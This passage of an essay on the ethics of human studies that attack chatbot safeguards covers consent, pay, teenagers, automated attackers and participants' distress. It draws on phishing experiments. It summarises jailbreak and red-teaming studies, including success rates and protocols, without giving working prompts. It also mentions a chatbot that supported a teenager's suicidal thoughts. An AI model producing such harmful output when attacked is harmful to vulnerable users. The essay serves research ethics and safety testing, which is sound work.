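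The records also become more dangerous. Someone could lose a job if a log of them asking for racist jokes leaked without its context. SACHRP considered a similar problem in memory tests for people dependent on cocaine. The tests themselves were harmless, but disclosure could lead to legal trouble or unemployment, so the study qualified as minimal risk only with stronger confidentiality. The hate speech team should likewise separate names from prompts and restrict who can see the data. With those changes, a board might still find minimal risk, though the case would be less clear than with fake news.

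**Self-harm advice.** Most of the 80 may read such advice with no lasting effect, but it could be very dangerous for a few, and a low average risk doesn't make that acceptable. The team could screen out people with a history of self-harm, but screening depends on honest answers, creates a sensitive record, and will miss some people. SACHRP also worried about missing people in the exercise study, where a routine examination might not reveal an older volunteer's heart disease.

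Study design can remove much of the risk. If the team only needs to know whether the safeguard failed, the software can hide the reply and show only that the attempt succeeded. This makes the study somewhat less realistic, since people normally read one answer before writing the next attempt. The team should also have participants work in a room with a trained person, because staff can't help a remote participant who has closed the browser. If participants must read full replies alone at home, a board should treat the study as more than minimal risk and may reasonably refuse it.

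**Weapons information.** Participants may find the replies dull, and this version could be the least distressing after fake news. Yet it is the one most people would least like to see handled carelessly. The approval criterion concerns risks to subjects, but the main danger here is to everyone else. In HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP advised boards to examine harm to outsiders only when it exceeds minimal risk, which real weapons instructions could plainly do.

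Participants face risks too, including an investigation if somebody finds weapons instructions on their computer. The team can avoid most of these risks by having the chatbot guard a harmless invented secret instead, so that people who get past the safeguard obtain nothing useful. The team would learn less about how developers protect real weapons information, but it would need to explain to the board why the substitute was inadequate before the board allowed more realistic material. Recruiting poorly paid crowdworkers to work with that material would also be hard to defend as fair selection.

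### What the consent form must disclose

The Common Rule requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. The consent form must open with a short summary of the points most likely to help with that decision. It must also cover the study's purpose, procedures, duration, foreseeable risks and discomforts, and any benefits, and make clear that people can refuse or stop without penalty. If the study poses more than minimal risk, the form must explain whether compensation and treatment are available for an injury.

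The consent form for an attack study should begin by describing the content participants may see. "You may see offensive material" is too vague to help someone who can tolerate political lies but not descriptions of suicide. Researchers may worry that details will steer the attacks, which is why Yu and colleagues withheld examples of jailbreaks. But a form can list the topics and say how severe the replies may be without showing anyone how to obtain them. When participants choose the harm, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, the team should list the likely topics and state that it can't predict every reply.

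Participants should also know what the team records. A screen recording may capture private messages and browser tabs as well as prompts. The consent form has to describe how far the team will keep identifiable records confidential. Participants need to know this before they start, because they may type something they would be ashamed to see quoted.

Participants who use their own chatbot accounts may be banned, and could lose a paid subscription and years of saved conversations. The simplest remedy is for researchers to get the developer's permission and supply the accounts. That may not be possible. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no response and did not test them. A team that uses participants' own accounts must at least warn them of the risk.

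Participants' legal risk is hard to describe because it varies with the content and the country. The consent form should mention any foreseeable legal risk in plain words. A university can't promise that a developer won't sue or that a prosecutor won't investigate. The form also can't ask participants to give up their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

The consent form should tell participants how their attacks might be used later. When researchers collect identifiable private information, the form must say whether they might remove the identifiers and share the data for future studies. Prompts with no names attached may fall outside that requirement, but participants would still have good reason to want to know. Yu and colleagues used software to turn 729 failed attempts into successful attacks, and some people who would happily take part in an experiment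 might not want to contribute to a public collection of working jailbreaks. The form should also give a deadline for withdrawing data, because nobody can recall a dataset after publication.

### Paying for successful attacks

The Common Rule allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence, but it doesn't define undue influence or set a maximum payment. HHS has given notice of a rule that would redefine undue influence for vulnerable subjects, according to Gill, who opposes it.

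NeurIPS addresses the opposite problem, underpayment. According to the checklists in *Bounded Reasoning* and *Value Entanglement*, workers should earn at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. A Swiss team that hires workers in a much poorer country might therefore offer several times the local wage. That pay is fair, but it could also persuade someone to accept material they would otherwise avoid. Reducing the worker's exposure to the material is a better remedy than cutting the wage, which would leave them facing the same material for less money.

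Paying participants for each successful attack raises a different problem, because the pressure continues after they sign the consent form. Suppose a participant earns $5 per success and begins to feel ill after three. The Common Rule guarantees that they can stop without penalty, and strictly speaking they can, since they keep the $15. But they give up what they would have earned by continuing, and more skilled participants give up more. The people who succeed most often also see the most harmful replies, so paying per success rewards exposure to those replies.

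Paying participants for each successful attack can also affect the results. It gives them reason to find one weakness and repeat it, or to choose whichever harm the chatbot is least protected against. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what a motivated attacker would do, but a study of ordinary users' persistence would partly measure their response to money.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding success. Real attackers have motives, and people paid a flat fee may give up after two refusals and miss a serious fault. Prizes at a contest such as Penn State's can also attract people who enjoy the challenge. These arguments are strongest for mild content and for participants who don't depend on the money. For hate speech or self-harm advice, a board should insist on flat pay for time, as in the fake news experiment. If a team needs an incentive, it can add a small, capped bonus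 for clear reports of what happened, including failures.

### Teenagers

Research on children requires permission from a parent or guardian and, in most cases, the child's assent, meaning active agreement. Two recent studies followed this rule with teenagers who audited AI systems, testing them repeatedly to find patterns such as bias. Neither study asked participants to obtain dangerous instructions.

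For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues ran two-hour workshops with 17 people aged 13 to 17. The participants tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search bar by producing output they thought was wrong or possibly harmful, or that they disagreed with. They earned $10 an hour. A review board approved the workshops.

The researchers told participants not to enter personal information or prompts unsuitable for school. They recorded the laptop screens without sound and, to protect privacy, took notes instead of recording the whole session. They talked with participants throughout, and everyone discussed the results afterwards.

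The school rule was easy for a teenager to understand, but it restricted only the prompts. An innocent prompt can still produce inappropriate output, which the researchers let participants note on their worksheets. The presence of adults therefore mattered more than it would have with a perfectly filtered system.

For *Learning AI Auditing* (2025), Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues spent two weeks with 14 participants aged 14 and 15 at a science centre's summer programme. Guardians gave consent, the teenagers assented, and the University of Pennsylvania's board approved the protocol. The group chose to examine how the image model behind TikTok's filters changed the race, gender and age of people shown in different occupations. The researchers repeated the audit and reached similar conclusions. They note that professional audits seldom consider age bias, which suggests that participants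 of this age can add something adults overlook.

These studies are a poor precedent for jailbreaking. SACHRP's advice on children, which HHS publishes, defines minimal risk by the lives of average, healthy children in safe environments, so a teenager's existing exposure to brutal material online doesn't raise the limit. Above minimal risk, the federal rules for research that HHS conducts or funds allow much less. A board can approve a study that offers the child a direct benefit. Without one, it can approve only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the subjects' own disorder or condition. Healthy teenagers attacking a chatbot have no such condition, so the remaining route is review by the Secretary of HHS and a panel of experts.

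A review board might approve the fake news protocol for teenagers if an adult is in the room. It almost certainly wouldn't approve the self-harm protocol, even though teenagers are themselves at risk of self-harm. Solyst and colleagues begin their paper with the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a chatbot supported his suicidal thoughts. A team that wants to protect such users can test the safeguards with prompts written by adults or software, and ask teenagers only about warnings and reporting tools.

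### Whether the study needs people

Before approving any of these protocols, a board should ask what software could do in place of the participants. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues, who had reviewed earlier red-teaming exercises, used software instead of recruiting people to study how the wording of instructions affects the results. They took instructions from five real exercises with human participants, had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions, and gave each version to an automated attacker. The simulations produced 22,500 attacks on five models.

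The attacker succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 per cent when the instructions defined harm explicitly and 18.7 per cent when they didn't. These comparisons are tentative because the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences among the five sets may explain part of the gaps. The researchers did control which harm to request, and that choice changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of model (1.31).

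If people respond in a similar way, a harmless-looking edit to the instructions could change how much disturbing text they see. A board should therefore read the instructions as closely as the consent form. A team could also first run its protocol with software in place of people, then give the board a sample of the replies and an estimate of how often disturbing ones occur, so that reviewers don't have to guess the risk.

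Simulations can't show whether a real person would feel ashamed, lose interest after one refusal or go home and try again. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is no substitute for research with human participants and hope it will motivate such studies. The method also still exposed people to disturbing material, because the researchers had to check what the software produced. They report reading narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm while doing so.

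## Harm from seeing and eliciting harmful output

Exposure harm is psychological harm to a participant from seeing or eliciting harmful output. It can range from a few minutes of disgust to a change in how people think of themselves. Review boards have little evidence for estimating it, for instance when deciding whether a study is minimal risk. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) found hardly any empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming and relied largely on older work about people who moderate social media.

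### Seeing, causing and playing a part

Participants in an attack study see harmful output whenever an attack succeeds, and that output wouldn't exist if they hadn't asked for it. Some play a malicious role, such as a racist or a stalker, to get it.

Someone who rates other people's transcripts sees harmful output without having elicited it. It is also possible to elicit such output without playing a role, and most novices in the fake news experiment by Yu and colleagues began by simply asking for the story. Professional testers often play a role, elicit the output and read it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a red-teamer may take on the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan that such a person would follow, and then judge how harmful the answer is. Feffer and colleagues warn that when software carries out the attacks, the people who read the results still face exposure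 similar to that of manual attackers.

Eliciting harmful output may hurt people in a different way from seeing it. The psychologist Brett Litz and others, writing about war veterans, used the term moral injury for the guilt and shame that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs". Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to red teaming in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. A person who elicits an insult has to explain to themselves why they asked for it, whereas someone who only reads it is free to condemn it, though they can suffer moral injury too.

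Pendse and colleagues support the argument with studies of people who did real harm. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and anxiety. The comparison is strained, because getting a chatbot to write something vile doesn't involve killing.

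Closer evidence comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, who surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 whose jobs involved moderating content, labelling data or red teaming. They report that the better a worker was at making a model produce harmful output, the worse that worker could feel about themselves. One red-teamer liked having a prepared list of prompts because it let them think "okay, I didn't come up with this". The list didn't make the model's answers any milder, so the relief must have come from not having written the prompts. This is a good hint that causing harmful output is harmful in itself to the person doing it, but it comes from one of only seven red-teamers interviewed.

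Most of the evidence about playing a malicious role comes from acting. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Gillespie and colleagues point to the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police. Unlike a lay participant in a single session, these actors and officers play their roles repeatedly.

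### Baumrind's objection to Milgram

Since Stanley Milgram published his obedience experiments in 1963, psychologists have argued about studies in which participants do something they find shameful. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room electric shocks of increasing voltage whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest voltage, and many trembled or sweated as they did it.

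In *Some Thoughts on Ethics of Research* (1964), the developmental psychologist Diana Baumrind objected to the distress that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments caused participants in the laboratory. She thought that committing acts they considered unworthy could also harm them by altering their self-image and their ability to trust authorities. In her view, telling them afterwards how the experimenter had tricked them wouldn't remove their responsibility for what they had done.

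Milgram replied in the same year that 84 per cent of his volunteers said they were glad to have taken part and only about 1 per cent were sorry. A psychiatrist who interviewed 40 of them found no sign of lasting injury. These results are reassuring but don't fully answer the objection, because people can be glad of an experience that also harmed them, and someone who suffered in a study has a motive to believe it was worthwhile.

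What troubled people most about Milgram's study was that he tricked participants into thinking there was a victim. Participants in an attack study know that they are dealing with software, and they have a respectable reason for what they type. Asking for racist text so that a developer can learn to block it is arguably no more unworthy than acting the part of a murderer.

Whether participants feel that way can be tested. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, by Slater and others, in which participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the person they were shocking was computer-generated. When the victim communicated only by text, as a chatbot does, the reaction was weaker but still clearly above the level at rest. So knowing that nobody is getting hurt reduces the stress without removing it. The experiment can't settle Baumrind's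 worry about self-image, which concerns effects that remain after the stress has passed.

### Twenty people and a stereotype about themselves

The most detailed measurements of lay attackers come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a KAIST study that recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans look down on these universities, which they call *jibangdae*, and the prejudice affects graduates in hiring, dating and marriage. People easily mistake it for a fair judgement of ability because they assume that university places depend on effort alone. The researchers therefore wanted attackers who had experienced the prejudice and would recognise its subtler forms.

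The researchers posted recruitment notices in two Korean online communities, with a warning about offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. A screening survey included questions about past discomfort over the stereotype and a standard questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling.

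Each session was a video call lasting 120 to 150 minutes, beginning with a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red teaming. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice produce harmful stereotypes about *jibangdae*, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. After a break of at least five minutes, with an optional breathing exercise, participants were interviewed and debriefed. They were entitled to the full $38 fee even if they stopped early.

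The 20 participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. They filled in psychological scales immediately before and after the 45-minute task.

| What the scale measured | Change after the task | Size of change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
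| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | – |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. But *d* can be large because a change was consistent across people, even if it wasn't severe. If everyone's distress had risen by about five points out of 100, *d* would have been even higher.

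The fall in group esteem is the least certain of these results. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = .049), and with ten comparisons, one might reach significance by chance. On the group esteem scale, participants became less confident that other people valued their group and felt less worthy as members of it, but their own regard for the group did not change significantly.

In the interviews, five participants described reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and accepted the discriminatory answers instead of disputing them. Two felt hurt and tense and feared their future might not turn out well. Some, for a while, saw themselves more as members of a group than as individuals, and two felt drained and ashamed.

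Participants tended to hear the chatbot as the voice of society because it had learned from what so many people write, and much of their pain came from this. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. They suspected that its insults revealed what others thought but were too polite to say, whereas an insult from a stranger would be only one person's opinion. Kim and colleagues recommend a short lesson on how language models produce text, which might help.

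Participants had mixed feelings about eliciting harmful output. One was hurt by the chatbot's answers but proud of having obtained them. Another was angry that they had succeeded so well, and a third felt more relieved when the chatbot refused. A fourth felt guilty about writing things that went against their values and about presenting other people's experiences as their own.

Trying to elicit harmful output can distress participants even when they never see any. One participant, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get a chatbot to agree that students at *jibangdae* (universities outside the Seoul area) are inferior. Hiding harmful replies would protect participants from what they might read, but it wouldn't have prevented this participant's shame.

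Kim and colleagues see a possible tension between succeeding at the task and staying well, but their correlations don't quite support this. Participants who felt more frustrated had larger rises in negative emotion (*r* = .54), and those who put in more effort tended to have less favourable changes in self-esteem (*r* = −.58). Frustration and effort may well be signs of struggling, and the researchers report no correlation between the number of successful attacks and distress. The claim that success itself harms participants still rests on interviews from this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues.

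### What the participants gained

Most of the 20 participants spoke well of the experience and were willing to do it again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Several said they had stopped seeing themselves as passive users of AI and begun to feel like guardians who could protect others with the same background. Experiences they had rarely found a safe place to discuss became a kind of expertise. Some planned to be more critical of chatbots' answers.

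These gains in agency should count, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for distress. Kim and colleagues had no scale for agency, so they couldn't compare it before and after, and scores for positive emotion didn't change. The participants were also talking to the people who had just taught them that red teaming makes AI safer, and a polite person would probably look for something good to say. As with Milgram's volunteers, participants could have been harmed and still felt glad afterwards.

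Still, a board shouldn't treat people from stigmatised groups as too fragile to take part. They had their own reason to do this work, and one of them thought better AI was worth the hurt. Respect for persons, one of the Belmont principles, is a reason to let adults make that choice, provided they know roughly what harm to expect.

### What the Korean study leaves open

A sample of twenty people from one country, aged 19 to 38, can't show how often strong reactions occur in general. The screening removed the people most likely to react badly, so an unscreened group might do worse. But it also selected people who had already been hurt by the stereotype, and someone testing whether a chatbot will produce fake news would probably find the task less upsetting.

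The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise in distress could have come from thinking about the stereotype at all, or from 45 minutes of demanding work (participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10). A second group could have read the same transcripts without writing any attacks, and a third could have written attacks using a stereotype about other people. Comparing the three groups would show how much of the harm comes from causing the output and how much from being its target.

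The researchers also did not follow up with participants. Participants completed the last scales before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so nobody knows whether their distress had subsided by the end of the call or a month later. They could ask for free counselling for a week afterwards. None reported lasting distress, which is mildly encouraging, but some may have had it without reporting it.

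### Why Anthropic's crowdworkers seemed to enjoy it

An earlier and much larger study, the red-teaming project that Anthropic ran between November 2021 and June 2022, left a more positive impression. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who had looked after workers exposed to harmful content at technology companies, then built protections into the task for their 324 attackers. The instructions described the kind of content workers might see and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory. The researchers also recommended breaks, time limits, and switching to less harmful tasks.

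The researchers treated reading and labelling other people's transcripts as the riskier job, so they reserved it for a small group hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. They paid these reviewers at least $20 an hour and gave them a chat channel for support. Reviewers could preview each transcript and skip any they did not want to read.

Pendse and colleagues would expect the attackers to be at greater risk, because attacking involves causing the harm and acting it out. Control over the subject probably explains the disagreement. Anthropic's attackers chose their subjects and could anticipate the output, while its reviewers read whatever strangers had thought up. The Korean participants had neither group's advantage, because they had to cause the output on a subject the researchers had fixed. Nobody seems to have tested whether control over the subject matters more than causing the output.

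Ganguli and colleagues report that their red team enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. The survey evidence for this is limited to 49 responses from 15 people about the reviewing task. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 1.73 for feeling attentive, 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for ashamed. One wrote, "These tasks are so fun." Pendse and colleagues cite the survey as a sign that red-teamers felt positive, but it didn't measure how people felt after attacking.

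Self-selection may also have made the results look more favourable. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and anyone who disliked the task could do it once and never return. That freedom to leave seems to have protected workers, but it also means that the opinions of those who stayed are weak evidence of how those who left felt.

Another reason not to assume the findings still hold in 2026 is that chatbots now write far more convincingly than the models Anthropic's workers attacked. Kim's participants judged answers more harmful when the tone was realistic and human, and some were amused at first but not once the answers became more lifelike.

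### From full-time moderators to a single session

Most of what researchers know about long-term exposure concerns content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. Gillespie and colleagues describe moderators whose mental health problems, including documented cases of PTSD, continued long after the job ended. They add that the standard American psychiatric manual lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work as a possible cause of PTSD.

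Respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues were exposed repeatedly, for far longer than a single 45-minute session. Of all respondents, 61 per cent spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week, in stretches of about an hour and a half, so a 45-minute session is a twentieth of that weekly time. Sleep was poorer among respondents with longer weekly exposure (*r* = .36) and longer unbroken exposure (*r* = .43). A survey can't prove that exposure caused the poor sleep, but the pattern is what one would expect if the amount of exposure matters. Even in this group, average sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares were rare.

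Moderators and lay attackers also see different material. Moderators often watch videos of real people suffering, and Pendse and colleagues note that some turn off the sound to make this bearable. Most lay attackers get text that a machine has made up. It would therefore be wrong to apply a rate of PTSD among moderators to people who attack a chatbot once.

Some findings about moderators apply better to people who attack AI safeguards. People vary widely in what upsets them, and many don't seek help when they need it. Attackers can also face things that moderators don't, such as having to prompt an AI to insult their own group. The Korean results show that a single session can measurably raise distress, but they aren't evidence for or against permanent injury.

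Participants may also be doing similar work elsewhere. A crowdworker might take part in a red-teaming study on Monday and label violent text for another client on Tuesday, and no review board would see their total exposure. A research team could at least ask participants what similar work they have done that week. Members of stigmatised groups may bear a disproportionate share of the harm. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, and list the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers among the problems they found. One worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a diverse testing team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect.

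### Do warnings help?

A content warning is the easiest protection to provide and probably the most common. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) found that such warnings had no effect on how people felt after seeing negative material but made them feel worse beforehand. According to *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the analysis covered 12 studies. Nine measured emotional reactions to the material, and five measured anxiety before it appeared.

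Experiments don't show that warnings keep people away from negative material, so a warning may not keep vulnerable people out of a study. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 per cent of students thought that a warning would make them avoid material, while 22 per cent thought that it would draw them in. But Bridgland and colleagues found that warnings either had no effect on avoidance or, in certain circumstances, increased engagement with the material. A plausible explanation for the increase is that material becomes more appealing when it seems forbidden, and a study advertised as a chance to make an AI misbehave could be especially tempting.

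These experiments tested people who were about to view material, and most had presumably already agreed to take part in a study. They can't show how many people would decline to join an attack study after reading a frank description of it, or how a warning affects someone who will cause the output themselves. Researchers should keep the warning for informed consent, but a board shouldn't count it as lowering the risk to those who go ahead.

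For *SURE* (2026), a paper on a dataset for AI safety, researchers hired crowdworkers through a contractor and instructed the contractor to warn them that the data might contain harmful content. On the evidence so far, such a warning probably did little to change how the workers felt. The researchers also had a language model generate part of the dataset to reduce people's exposure to the material, which was more useful than the warning.

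### Stopping, time limits and choice of topic

The right to stop is essential to consent, but people who are having a bad time don't always use it, so a low dropout rate doesn't show that nobody is suffering. Everyone in the Korean study could leave early with full pay. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, but only one participant stopped early, by ten minutes, so at least four of those five carried on to the end. Participants had accepted a mission, and many wanted more time.

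Participants find it harder to leave a study when somebody with authority is watching. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students tested image generators in an exercise that involved faculty supervisors. The organisers told both students and supervisors, before recruitment and again before data collection, that they could drop out without consequences. Repeating the offer was sensible, but a student might still hesitate to abandon something that their own supervisor supports. Skipping one transcript after a preview, as Anthropic's reviewers could, is easier because nobody has to announce that they can't cope.

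A time limit reduces participants' exposure to harmful output. The figures on sleep give some reason to think that long unbroken sessions are worse, but they don't establish a safe length. In the Korean study, 45 minutes was enough to raise distress, yet most participants found it too short, so people's wish to continue is a poor guide to when they should stop. Researchers who want more data could schedule a second session on another day and ask about distress before it begins.

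Letting participants choose their topics makes sense because they know better than anyone which subjects would hurt them. Ganguli and colleagues' workers chose their topics freely and were cheerful, but the study never compared free choice with assigned topics. Free choice can also leave gaps in the findings. If most people avoid the topic of self-harm, researchers will learn little about how safeguards against it fail, and a developer could mistake the lack of attacks for evidence that the safeguards work. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording which topics people avoid.

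Prepared prompts might ease the guilt people feel about writing harmful ones, as they did for the red-teamer who was glad not to have thought of them. They suit a study of how people judge harmful answers, but not a study of how untrained people attack, because there the researchers want to observe the participants' own ideas.

Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing "de-roling" from the theatre, where actors use small rituals to separate themselves from a character after a performance. A participant could attack from a separate account under an invented name, then close the account and talk about how the role felt. Kim and colleagues propose that finding a thoughtful refusal should count as an achievement, as finding a failure does. Both ideas would take little effort and fit what participants said about shame and relief, but no trial has tested either one with lay attackers.

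### Screening and follow-up

Screening is easier to defend when a study's content is likely to revive past trauma. But five of the 20 people who passed the Korean screening still had worrying reactions. The questionnaire looked for signs of trauma and may have done that well, but several of the reactions involved shame or hopelessness about belonging to a group. Questions closer to the study's subject might work better, since participants who were more satisfied with their university had smaller rises in distress (*r* = −.45). With only 20 people, that correlation is worth testing further but doesn't yet justify excluding anyone. Nobody knows how the seven people whom the researchers excluded would have reacted.

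Live monitoring, which is practical with 20 people on video calls, gave researchers a chance to notice distress that participants might not have reported later. Organisers can't give the same attention to thousands of contest entrants, and tend to provide a list of helplines or a therapist on call instead. *Going PLACES* mentions an extensive list of links to psychological support. The number of participants who use such a list is a poor measure of how many need it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, all nine red-teamers had access to professional support, but only five had used it.

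Gillespie and colleagues make the same point about a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. It isn't evidence of safety, because people may also stay away because of stigma or because they don't realise that help is available. Some of the organisers' confidence may still have been justified, since a few minutes with a chatbot in a crowded hall is a mild exposure for most people.

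Peer support may help more than counselling. Pendse and colleagues cite research on moderators in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services made no significant difference. The comparison is hard to interpret, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to see a counsellor. Still, participants who attack a chatbot alone at home have no colleagues to talk to. A group debriefing would let them talk to other participants, if they are willing to give up some privacy.

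The simplest improvement is for researchers to follow up with every participant. They could ask each person to rate their distress at the end of the session, the next day and a month later, and offer help each time. People who wouldn't call a helpline might still answer a short question. The team would have to keep contact details for longer, stored apart from the attack logs, and participants should be able to opt out, since some would rather forget the experience. The ratings would give future review boards figures on how long the distress lasts.

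## What phishing experiments teach about deception and debriefing

Security researchers ran experiments on phishing long before anyone recruited the public to attack chatbots. In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy, usually by email, to get a password or other sensitive information. In many of the experiments, researchers sent realistic fake messages to people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers have argued ever since about when they may deceive people and about the value of debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what a study was about, correcting false beliefs and offering help.

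### Why the targets don't know

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, want an experiment to expose participants to no risk and to measure the success rate of a real attack, rather than just a lower or upper bound on it. These aims conflict because people who expect a trick behave differently.

A 2005 report by the company Mailfrontier found that people correctly identified 83 per cent of phishing emails but only 52 per cent of genuine ones. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz thought this showed only that people grow suspicious when they know about a test. *The design of phishing studies* supports their interpretation, because its informed participants were significantly better than uninformed ones at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

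Surveys avoid deception, but phishing victims may be too ashamed to report that they were tricked, or may not know it. Researchers have therefore turned to field experiments, in which they send phishing messages to people in their ordinary surroundings. Sommestad and Karlzén combined 48 papers in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* and found that people fell for the messages 21 per cent of the time on average.

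### When a board can waive consent

Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent for a study like this only if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably use that information without the identifiers.
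- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

The 2018 revision added the condition about identifiers. The others are older, and Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists them alongside its own advice.

A phishing experiment in people's real inboxes usually deceives them without having asked for their consent. Deception and lack of consent can also occur separately. Milgram's volunteers agreed to take part in an experiment that then deceived them, while a researcher who watches a crowd may ask nobody's consent but tell no lies.

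Damage to the results can count as a reason why consent is impracticable, but a team should first consider designs in which people at least know they are being studied. It could recruit them for a two-month study of their browsing habits and send the phishing email near the end, when they have stopped thinking about the researchers. Or it could invite them to do an hour of office work, place a phishing email among the tasks, and ask for consent again after the debriefing.

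The conditions cover rights as well as risk because researchers can wrong people without harming them. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reports a field experiment on Twitter for which a board at MIT waived consent. The paper argues that the risk was minimal because users are often wrong about who runs an account anyway. The researchers did not debrief the users. The fact that users are often misled suggests that the experiment did little harm, but it doesn't justify the deception, because a person who is often lied to is still owed honesty by a university.

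Oregon State's advice is stricter than the federal conditions. The university considers deception generally unacceptable if participants might have declined to take part had they known the study's true purpose. Field phishing experiments can hardly meet that standard, since some targets would almost certainly have refused.

### A fake message from a friend

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes an attack that the researchers carried out in April 2005 on students aged 18 to 24 at their own university, Indiana. They wanted to find out how much more dangerous phishing becomes when the message seems to come from a friend. They collected information about friendships from public social network pages and checked it against the university's address book to make sure that every target was a student.

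Each message linked to a site that asked for the student's university password but clearly didn't belong to the university. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The university's system checked the passwords, so the researchers could count successes without storing any passwords.

Of the 487 students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72 per cent) entered a valid password, a higher rate than the researchers had expected. In the control group, 15 of 94 (16 per cent) did so.

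The researchers then deceived the victims a second time by showing students who logged in a false notice that the server was overloaded and they should try again later. The researchers wanted to count how many would remain deceived, and a few students entered their passwords more than 80 times. The study's main comparison didn't need this notice, so the ethics board should have asked for a separate justification.

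The board exempted the collection of data from social networks but sent the phishing attack to a full committee, which waived consent. According to slides by Jagatic and colleagues, the benefits the team presented included a baseline for designing defences and greater public awareness of phishing. The team also cited an accepted kind of experiment without consent, in which a researcher pretends to be unconscious on a pavement and records who stops to help.

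After three days, the team emailed a debriefing to the participants, with links to a website and an anonymous blog. Of the 1,731 participants, 921 had received attacks, and the researchers had used the names and addresses of the other 810 as senders. Thirty people complained to the university's support centre, and the researchers excluded the data of the seven who asked them to. The blog attracted 440 posts, most of them supportive.

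These figures probably understate the distress. No one who posted on the blog admitted to falling for the attack, although hundreds of students had. People who won't admit anonymously that they were fooled are unlikely to complain to a support centre. The supportive posts on the blog are also hard to interpret, because outsiders had come there from a technology site, and some of them abused the students who complained. The researchers removed offensive posts and eventually closed the blog.

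Some critics called the experiment illegal or fraudulent and wanted the university to expel or prosecute the researchers. Many wrongly believed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. "I didn't know I was being used," one participant said in a Honolulu Advertiser story. *Students make easy bait* (2005), an editorial in the student newspaper, the Indiana Daily Student, warned that a university loses support for its research when students feel victimised.

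The supposed senders had a different complaint. They heard from friends about messages they had never sent, and at first thought they had a virus. The version of *Social Phishing* published in 2007 acknowledges that some may have unnecessarily changed their passwords and installed antivirus software near the end of a semester. The attack involved them without their consent, although they were not its targets.

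Peter Finn, a member of the review board that approved the Indiana studies, defended them in HeraldNet's *Phishing to stop e-mail scams*. He said the likely harm came nowhere near that of real phishing attacks. That is true, but the standard for minimal risk is daily life, and an experiment can be much less harmful than a crime and still exceed it. A better argument is that phishing emails are themselves part of daily life. But in 2005, an attack that used a student's friendships was far less familiar than a fake message from a bank.

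### Can debriefing do harm?

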